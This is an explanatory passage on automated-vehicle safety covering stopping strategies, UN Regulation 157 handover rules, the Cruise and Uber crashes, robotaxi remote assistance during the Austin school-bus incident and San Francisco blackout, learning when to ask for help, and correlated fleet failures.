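A shield can guarantee that the car stops without hitting anything and still leave it in a dangerous place. Suppose a car has stopped in a freeway lane just beyond a bend. A driver coming round the bend at 105 km/h sees it from 80 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 115 metres to stop, and so hits the stationary car at about 73 km/h.

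*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes account of this danger. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the shoulder. This helps only where there is a shoulder and the car can still assess the traffic beside it.

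A robotaxi that stops at an emergency scene because it can't interpret flashing lights and hoses may block the next ambulance, endangering people who may be nowhere near the car. Koopman notes that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was already in conflict with San Francisco over interference with emergency crews before its best-known crash. Moving a few metres can be safer than staying put. Regulation 157 allows suitably equipped cars to leave their lane to form a corridor for emergency vehicles where national rules or common practice call for one.

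### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the street while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian who had started crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

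| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking at this moment would have avoided contact |
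| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi was right to stop at first, but its attempt to pull over made things worse. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but the software had misidentified what happened. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

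The investigators found no hardware or software fault. Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect that the car could have tracked the pedestrian through these events. Koopman disagrees, arguing that robotaxis must respond reasonably to most bad events that other people cause. The software had tracked her until shortly before the collision, so it had evidence that a person was nearby even after it lost track of her.

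The car could also have followed a rule that required no such reasoning, which was to wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that this would have avoided the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. On a street with a 25 mph limit, blocking traffic for a few minutes would have done little harm. The same rule could be dangerous in a freeway lane, so a developer has to decide in advance where the car should stay put after a collision and where it should clear the road.

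### How long a driver needs

A car with a licensed driver in the front seat has another option. But a successful handover takes several steps:

1. The car raises an alarm.
2. The driver looks up and pays attention.
3. The driver works out what is happening and why the car needs help.
4. The driver brakes, steers or decides to do neither.
5. The driver's control becomes steady.

Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first action, so a short takeover time doesn't show that the driver understood the situation or drove well afterwards.

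*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request to take over was only visual. They responded sooner when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a designer who plans for the average driver will leave many people too little time.

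For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway, sometimes while reading a magazine, and asked them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The median response took about 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. Drivers under no pressure may be checking the road before they take the wheel, so a slower response is not necessarily worse.

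Drivers take much longer to regain steady control than to make a first response. *Transition to Manual*, another simulator experiment, published in 2014 by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At motorway speed, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Unsteady steering isn't necessarily dangerous on a straight, empty road, but it could be in a narrow lane between cones.

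### The ten-second rule

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must begin a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. Until then it keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not come to a standstill unless the situation requires it or a braking pulse used as a warning at low speed causes it. The warning must become stronger within four seconds. Once the stopping manoeuvre begins, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

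At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

| At 130 km/h | Time since the demand | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Latest point for a stronger warning | 4 s | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre | 10 s | 361 m |
| Standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 19 s | 524 m |

These rules come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) records the increase in the speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Later changes deal with other matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) concerns terminology and lane changes, and an amendment due for a vote in March 2027 covers use across several territories, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation may matter less in future, because GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal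 for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules for automated driving.

The ten-second rule assumes the system can keep driving safely while the driver gets ready. That is reasonable if the system has detected heavy rain or fading lane markings, but much less so if the alarm means the policy is in a situation unlike its training. The regulation lets the system start its stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, but in an unfamiliar situation every component may be working.

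Even the events the regulation calls "unplanned" are foreseeable. It defines them as unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening", and lists roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a lorry. If there is a sudden threat of collision, the system must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if that is at least as safe, without relying on the driver.

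The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must have shown at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If the signs stop, the car gives a warning and, at most 15 seconds later, issues a transition demand. When any transition demand begins, the car switches off films and games on its own screens. These measures help with attention, but a driver who is awake and facing forward may still not know what the car needs help with.

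### Why people stop watching

At Level 2, and during road tests with a safety driver, a person has to watch the road continuously. This becomes harder as the system improves, because the person rarely sees it go wrong. If a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 kilometres and averages 50 km/h, its driver watches for 200 hours between serious mistakes.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how this can go wrong. An Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes in detail both the software and the person who was supposed to supervise it.

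The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the category, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would keep crossing. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then withhold emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and to rely on the operator. The operator received no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at just over 40 mph and was less than four metres from her.

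The operator was looking down at a phone she had been using to stream a video. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

She had spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Yet she could respond to a clear request. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

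NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the decline in attention that comes from supervising a system that rarely fails. Streaming a video is more deliberate than an ordinary lapse, and one crash isn't enough to tell how common such behaviour is. But NTSB cited similar findings from aviation, air traffic control and the grounding of a passenger ship, and concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

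Uber had meanwhile removed other protections. Five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat. During tests, Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking, a simple backup system of the sort described above, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could run alongside its own.

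Training a policy on a wider range of situations can make this problem worse. If the policy handles more of them, the driver takes over less often, and so gets less practice and has less reason to expect a handover. The situations the policy still can't handle are also likely to be the strangest. The car may still be safer overall, but a developer can't assume that the driver is as good a backup as before.

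### When a handover can work

Handover works best when the car can predict its own limits. A motorway exit is the simplest case, because it is on the map. For planned events like this, Regulation 157 requires the car to demand that the driver take over early enough that it could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. A car that holds 130 km/h until it begins to stop must make the demand at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed the exit and had to restart a stopped car, but would not have faced an emergency.

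Handing over control can also work when conditions change gradually, such as when fog thickens, provided the car asks for help before its sensors become unreliable. The car can give the person more time by slowing down. If it detects a lane closure 300 metres ahead while travelling at 105 km/h, it will arrive in about 10 seconds, but braking gently to 50 km/h extends this to about 17. The person still needs longer than that before their steering is fully steady, though unsteady steering is less dangerous at 50 km/h.

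A sudden conflict leaves no such margin. If a pedestrian steps out 1.5 seconds ahead of the car, most drivers who aren't already watching will not have touched the brake by the time the car reaches the pedestrian. The car has to respond by itself, and asking the driver to take over at that moment may add confusion.

Software can also decide who should be driving. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained a manager to choose between a human and an automated driver in simulation. In some cases, the team performed up to 187% as well as its better driver did alone. But the manager chooses again only after the car has broken a limit, such as by coming too close to another vehicle. That could be far too late if the human has been reading and needs several seconds to become the better choice.

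A robotaxi can't use any of these handovers. Its passengers may have no licence, may be asleep or drunk, and are usually in the back seat. When Slade's Waymo sped through the roadworks on Highway 101, neither he nor his fiancée was expected to drive. If the car can't reach a safe stopping place on its own, it needs outside help.

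## Asking a remote person for help

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars remotely. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, the car sends one of them a request. In remote assistance, that person answers a question or suggests a path, and the automated system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates directly.

In letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, seven American developers described their arrangements for remote help in some detail. The letters are the companies' own accounts, and several leave out figures that Markey had requested.

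### How a request runs

The car's software triggers a request for help. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example of a cause. Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a car that meets odd traffic controls where passengers get in and out. The car stops, then sends the remote worker information about the scene and a plan for getting through. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. Before moving, the car checks the plan against what its sensors currently detect, and it stays stopped if something is in the way, whatever the worker suggested.

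Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed confidently, as an extra check. The request goes to any available worker with the right certification, and an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually decides what to do before the answer arrives. It can also reject the advice or delay following it. In one video Waymo cites, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

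If no answer comes, Aurora's lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway.

Developers can also learn from requests what to improve. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so these percentages don't establish that the cars need help less often.

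### Driving from a desk

Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection. If the picture reaches the remote driver 300 milliseconds late, a car at 10 mph has moved 1.3 metres, and one at 65 mph has moved almost 9 metres. The driver's command then takes time to travel back.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. A worker can take control only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla uses this to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

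Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But it has built a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey in February. The tool gives the worker far less control than Tesla's does.

### What the companies would not disclose

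*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Markey's office in March 2026, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead.

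Those are fair objections to ranking companies by a single number, but weaker reasons to withhold the number, since it would help outsiders judge whether a company has enough staff.

The public figures set only a loose upper limit on how often remote workers help the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. If every worker answered requests without a break and spent 30 seconds on each, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every 2.8 miles. The actual rate is presumably much lower, but the published figures are consistent with both one answer every 10 miles and one every 1,000.

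The companies were more open about delay, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140, and 500 at worst |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 (median) |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 (median) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |

Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The delay probably matters less for advice, because most of the change on the road happens while the worker is thinking. A pedestrian walks about 35 centimetres in a quarter of a second, but about 14 metres in the ten seconds a worker might need to study the scene and reply. The car's own check has to allow for changes during that time.

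Markey also criticised Waymo for basing about half of its remote workers in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for staff in the United States. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote workers. He also promised a bill covering the workers' location, qualifications and connection delays.

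### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin school-bus incident of 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that, according to his report.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a school bus stopped to pick up students shortly before 8 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.

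The Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then overtook the Waymo and passed the bus. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The car had done the right thing until it received the answer. It could reject advice, but that didn't help, probably because the advice was about what the scene meant rather than about a physical obstacle. The car could check that no child was in its path. But if its software couldn't determine whether the signals were active, it had no good basis for overruling a person who said they weren't. If the software had already classified them as active with fairly high confidence, it gave the person's answer too much weight. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the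 cause. The worker was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff can't explain this case.

Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car passes a stopped school bus. If each answered wrongly once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But both would be looking at the same video, so their errors would often coincide. Each question would also occupy two workers, which matters when many cars need help at once.

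### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the cars had coped at first, but the requests built up as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion.

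Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., let passengers finish trips already in progress, and began parking the cars or returning them to depots. It later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. That was about two per car, since just over 800 cars had entered the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo had at first refused to give the commission the number of stops, calling it a trade secret.

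At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible reasons for the jams, which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected every suggestion they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage did affect mobile networks. Waymo's explanation points to the queue, but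 it doesn't rule out the other causes for some of the cars.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is only partly convincing, because the rule that made the cars send so many requests was in their software. More staff would have shortened the queue, but so would a rule that took account of the outage.

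Waymo has since changed that rule. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Jain, quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency. At the hearing in March, the company declined to say when it would have enough staff to answer faster in an emergency.

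The update should help in the next blackout, provided the message reaches the cars. It would help less in an earthquake, where cars might encounter rubble, closed streets and people walking in the road, each of which could lead a car to ask a different question. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

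### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

A queue can form quickly. Suppose 70 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 140 a minute, so if 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 26 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
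| 10 minutes | 600 | 4 minutes 17 seconds |

In less than five minutes, every new request waits more than two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage under the California commission's definition. If arrivals drop to 100 a minute after ten minutes, the workers still need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

These numbers are illustrative and don't reconstruct the blackout. In a real fleet, a car waiting for help doesn't reach the next traffic light without power, so new requests arrive more slowly. But a stopped car may block others, which then request help too.

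The company could prevent this backlog by having 100 workers on duty, cutting the time per request to 21 seconds, or reducing the number of requests by 30%. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This works best before many cars are waiting for help.

Ranking requests by urgency doesn't shorten the queue, but it can get answers sooner to the cars that most need them. If 20 of every 200 requests are urgent, such as those from cars blocking an ambulance, the workers can deal with all of them almost immediately. The backlog still grows by 60 requests a minute, but it consists of less urgent cases. Smith points out that the order also matters when robotaxis block one another, because answering the second car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves.

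### A mathematical case for asking

An agent that learns only by trial and error has to make mistakes to learn their consequences, which is unacceptable if a mistake could kill someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead.

At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ. It either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs for all T steps gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is

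R = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues wanted the regret to approach zero as T grows, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as well.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action for one input x′ is nearly as safe for a similar input x:

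| μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and L limits how much safety can change with distance.

This assumption alone isn't enough. A long road might have many short stretches, with either left or right safer on each. If an answer about one stretch doesn't help with the others, an agent that rarely asks has to guess on most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case the risks add up until catastrophe is almost certain, even with a mentor who would never cause one.

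The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires that the inputs aren't too concentrated in one place and that the class has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many inputs the class can match with every possible combination of actions. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor for help at random times and gives less weight to candidates that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every stored example in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take, and otherwise lets the agent act alone.

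With n numbers in each input, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a request at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million steps, these expressions come to the following:

| Numbers in each input | Regret | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These are upper limits on growth, not predictions, and they weaken quickly as inputs become more complex. A driving policy usually receives far more than ten numbers. The theorem shows that an agent can learn to need less help without taking catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many remote workers a robotaxi fleet needs.

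The mathematical mentor is also more dependable than a remote worker, and it answers immediately no matter how many other agents are asking. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that copies a wrong answer, as the car in Austin did, has no regret for that step. The assumption about similar inputs fails if the input omits an officer's raised arm.

In the original model, the agent faces the same inputs as the mentor it is compared with, but a driver's choices partly determine what happens next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their situation, and proves that they can still earn a high reward while asking for help less and less often.

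### Learning when to hand over

Experiments suggest that choosing the right moment to ask for help is hard. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark in which a novice agent decides at every step whether to act or let an expert take over. The expert controls the agent directly, so the tests resemble remote driving more than advice.

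The novice first masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces unfamiliar tasks with the help of an expert it has never worked with. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty of α times the expert's average reward per step. There is no penalty when α is 0, while relying on the expert throughout gives a net reward of about zero when α is 1. The researchers tested several values of α and combined the results into one score.

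One study compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Some methods asked when the novice agent's action probabilities showed little confidence, and others when the scene looked unlike those in training. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen beforehand, did better than more sophisticated methods in several environments.

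Signals based on the novice's confidence did clearly better than the detector of unfamiliar scenes in 10 of the 19 environments. The methods still left a lot of room for improvement, since a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a simple threshold on one signal is too limited for deciding when to ask.

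Random requests would make little sense for a robotaxi, which can drive for miles without needing help and then need it badly at one junction. The experts were also computer programs that were always available, and the penalty for asking them was fixed. During a blackout, the wait for help grows with every car that joins the queue.

### Asking too often and asking too late

A request is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the wait causes. Let p be the chance of a serious mistake if the car acts alone, q the chance after a person answers, H the harm from such a mistake and W the harm from waiting. The car should ask when

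(p − q) · H > W.

Suppose a serious mistake is as bad as blocking traffic for 10,000 seconds. At an ordinary dark junction, p might be 0.2% and q 0.1%, so the request is worth a wait of up to 10 seconds. With the four-minute queue from the earlier example, the car should take its turn and cross without help. If an officer is giving signals that the car can't interpret, p might be 20% and q 1%. Even a half-hour wait would then be worthwhile, though the car should find a better place to wait.

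Each request also delays other cars. In the example, 30 seconds of one worker's time delays every car behind it in the queue by 0.43 seconds. With 600 cars behind it, the total delay is more than four minutes, for a check worth 10 seconds. A car that considers only its own wait will ask too often when the system is busy. False alarms from a monitor have the same effect if each one triggers a request.

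But raising the threshold for asking can leave too little time for an answer. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it has to ask well before the junction or slow down first. Remote workers can't help with an imminent collision, and Waymo says it doesn't design requests for that purpose.

Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it waits for help by simply pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

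The formula also depends on the car's estimate of p. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it sends no request. Waymo's remote workers don't watch particular cars for signs of trouble, so when a robotaxi drives between traffic cones into a closed lane, the first person to notice may be a passenger or a highway patrol officer.

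## When many vehicles or machines share the same learned behaviour

Robotaxi companies generally run the same software in many cars, so if one car can't handle a situation, every other car that encounters it may fail too. Testing one car at a time doesn't measure this risk.

### The same average, but very different days

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 cars, and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. In the first fleet, the cars fail independently. In the second, a trigger that occurs on one day in 10,000 makes all 1,000 cars fail together. Both fleets average one car failure every ten days.

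| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any failure on a given day | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of ten or more on a given day | less than 1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% |
| Usual number on a day with any failure | 1 | 1,000 |

The first company can manage with one recovery crew. The second will almost never need a crew, and then it will need hundreds.

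Real fleets fall somewhere between the two. If N cars each fail with probability p, and any two cars' failures have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily total is

N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ).

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be with independent failures.

A shared trigger also makes a good safety record less informative. The independent fleet would have about 36 failures in a year, so a year without any would be strong evidence that the assumed failure rate was too high. The fleet with the shared trigger has a 96% chance of a year without failures, because the trigger has only 365 chances to occur in the fleet's 365,000 car-days.

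Cars with identical software can still fail at different times. Waymo's school-bus fault affected every car with the faulty release, but a car could commit the violation only when it met a stopped school bus, so the violations happened one at a time. The San Francisco blackout, by contrast, affected hundreds of cars in one evening, and their requests overwhelmed the remote staff.

A company could run two different policies, each in half of its cars, so that a trigger affecting only one policy would stop 500 cars instead of 1,000. But the two policies might follow different conventions at a narrow gap, and if both had trained in the same simulator, they might share the same blind spots. A single policy is also easier to fix, since one correction can repair the whole fleet.

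### Cars that learn their routes together

Cars can also delay one another without any of them malfunctioning. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) argues that cars which learn their routes at the same time could harm city traffic. These cars choose only a route, not how to steer or brake. They share a goal and a learning method, but not necessarily the same policy.

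The experiment has 22 drivers who make the same trip every day. They choose between a short route, where they must give way, and a longer one that has priority. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short route and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long one. In both cases, no driver gains by switching alone, so both patterns are stable, even though the second is worse for everyone.

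After 200 simulated days of human driving, the researchers replaced some drivers with learning cars. A single learning car quickly found the best route with every algorithm they tried. With ten learning cars, only two of the seven algorithms settled on a good solution, even after about 8,000 days, or 22 years of daily trips. These were IPPO and MAPPO, both multi-agent versions of PPO. Some of the others had trouble with only three to five learning cars.

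| Starting pattern | Algorithm | Learning cars (seconds) | Remaining human drivers (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the short route | MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| | IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| | the other five | 67.9–72.1 | 66.2–71.5 |
| Everyone on the long route | MAPPO and IPPO | 69.9 | 62.5–62.6 |
| | the other five | 77.5–84.2 | 60.2–61.1 |

With the good starting pattern, the five unsuccessful algorithms left human drivers with much longer trips than MAPPO did. With the bad one, human drivers saved a second or two because they stayed on the priority route while some of the learning cars left it. The learning cars had longer trips as a result.

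In another version, human drivers could react to the changes by switching routes. IPPO and MAPPO still settled, but the traffic drifted from the good pattern towards the bad one, and human trips averaged 74 to 78 seconds. Central control sometimes sped up learning, but it would require passengers to share their destinations. It also produced the longest human trips in the study, at 83.9 seconds. Donatus and colleagues add that a central controller creates a single point of failure.

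### Whether the cars would have to learn on real streets

Psarou and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid this disruption by training the cars in simulation, for four reasons:

- Traffic simulators reproduce ordinary flow fairly well, but real traffic is noisier and includes rare events such as accidents.
- The simulated commuters make the same trip at the same time every day, while real people change their plans.
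- People differ in how they choose routes, and one person may choose differently on similar days.
- A real road network can offer as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes between two places, far more than the two in the experiment.

If they are right, the thousands of training days would be days of real commuting. *URB*, a later paper by the same group (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), tested four algorithms on simulated road networks from three real towns, with learning cars making up 40% of the traffic. In Ingolstadt, the largest network, human drivers' trips normally took about four minutes, but they took 40 to 73 seconds longer while the cars were learning.

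After training, the effect on human drivers was much smaller, at most about six seconds in any of the three towns. The cars themselves beat the earlier human travel times with only one algorithm, and only in two of three runs in the smallest town. Simply always taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads worked better than all four algorithms in every town.

These results support the warning against training on public streets, but they don't show that a company would need to train there. It could train in an imperfect simulator and stop learning before deployment, or use a conventional route planner. Psarou and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but point out that policies trained in simulation often transfer poorly and that standard optimisation methods can be slow.

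### Charging cars for the delay they cause

The group proposes changing the reward. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) returned to the two-route network and made each car's reward depend partly on how much it delayed the others. Human trips averaged 51 to 52 seconds with the new reward, compared with 64 to 70 seconds, depending on the algorithm, with selfish rewards. The learning cars also became faster. However, the researchers designed this network so that the best outcome for each driver was also the best for everyone, which they say is rare in complex systems.

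Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tried a similar reward on real road networks. Car i receives

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β · mᵢ,

where eᵢ is its own travel time, mᵢ is the total delay it causes to everyone else, and β determines how much that delay counts. To find mᵢ, the researchers run the day again without car i and add up the changes in the other vehicles' travel times.

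Suppose a car can take a 300-second route and delay 20 other vehicles by 5 seconds each, or take a 305-second route and delay nobody. With β at 0, the car takes the first route. With β at 0.1, the reward is −310 for the first route and −305 for the second, so the car takes the second.

In Ingolstadt, 40% of 1,035 vehicles became learning cars. After 10,000 days of training, the researchers compared travel times with those before the change.

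| Reward | Human drivers | Learning cars | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| Delay to others included, β = 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |

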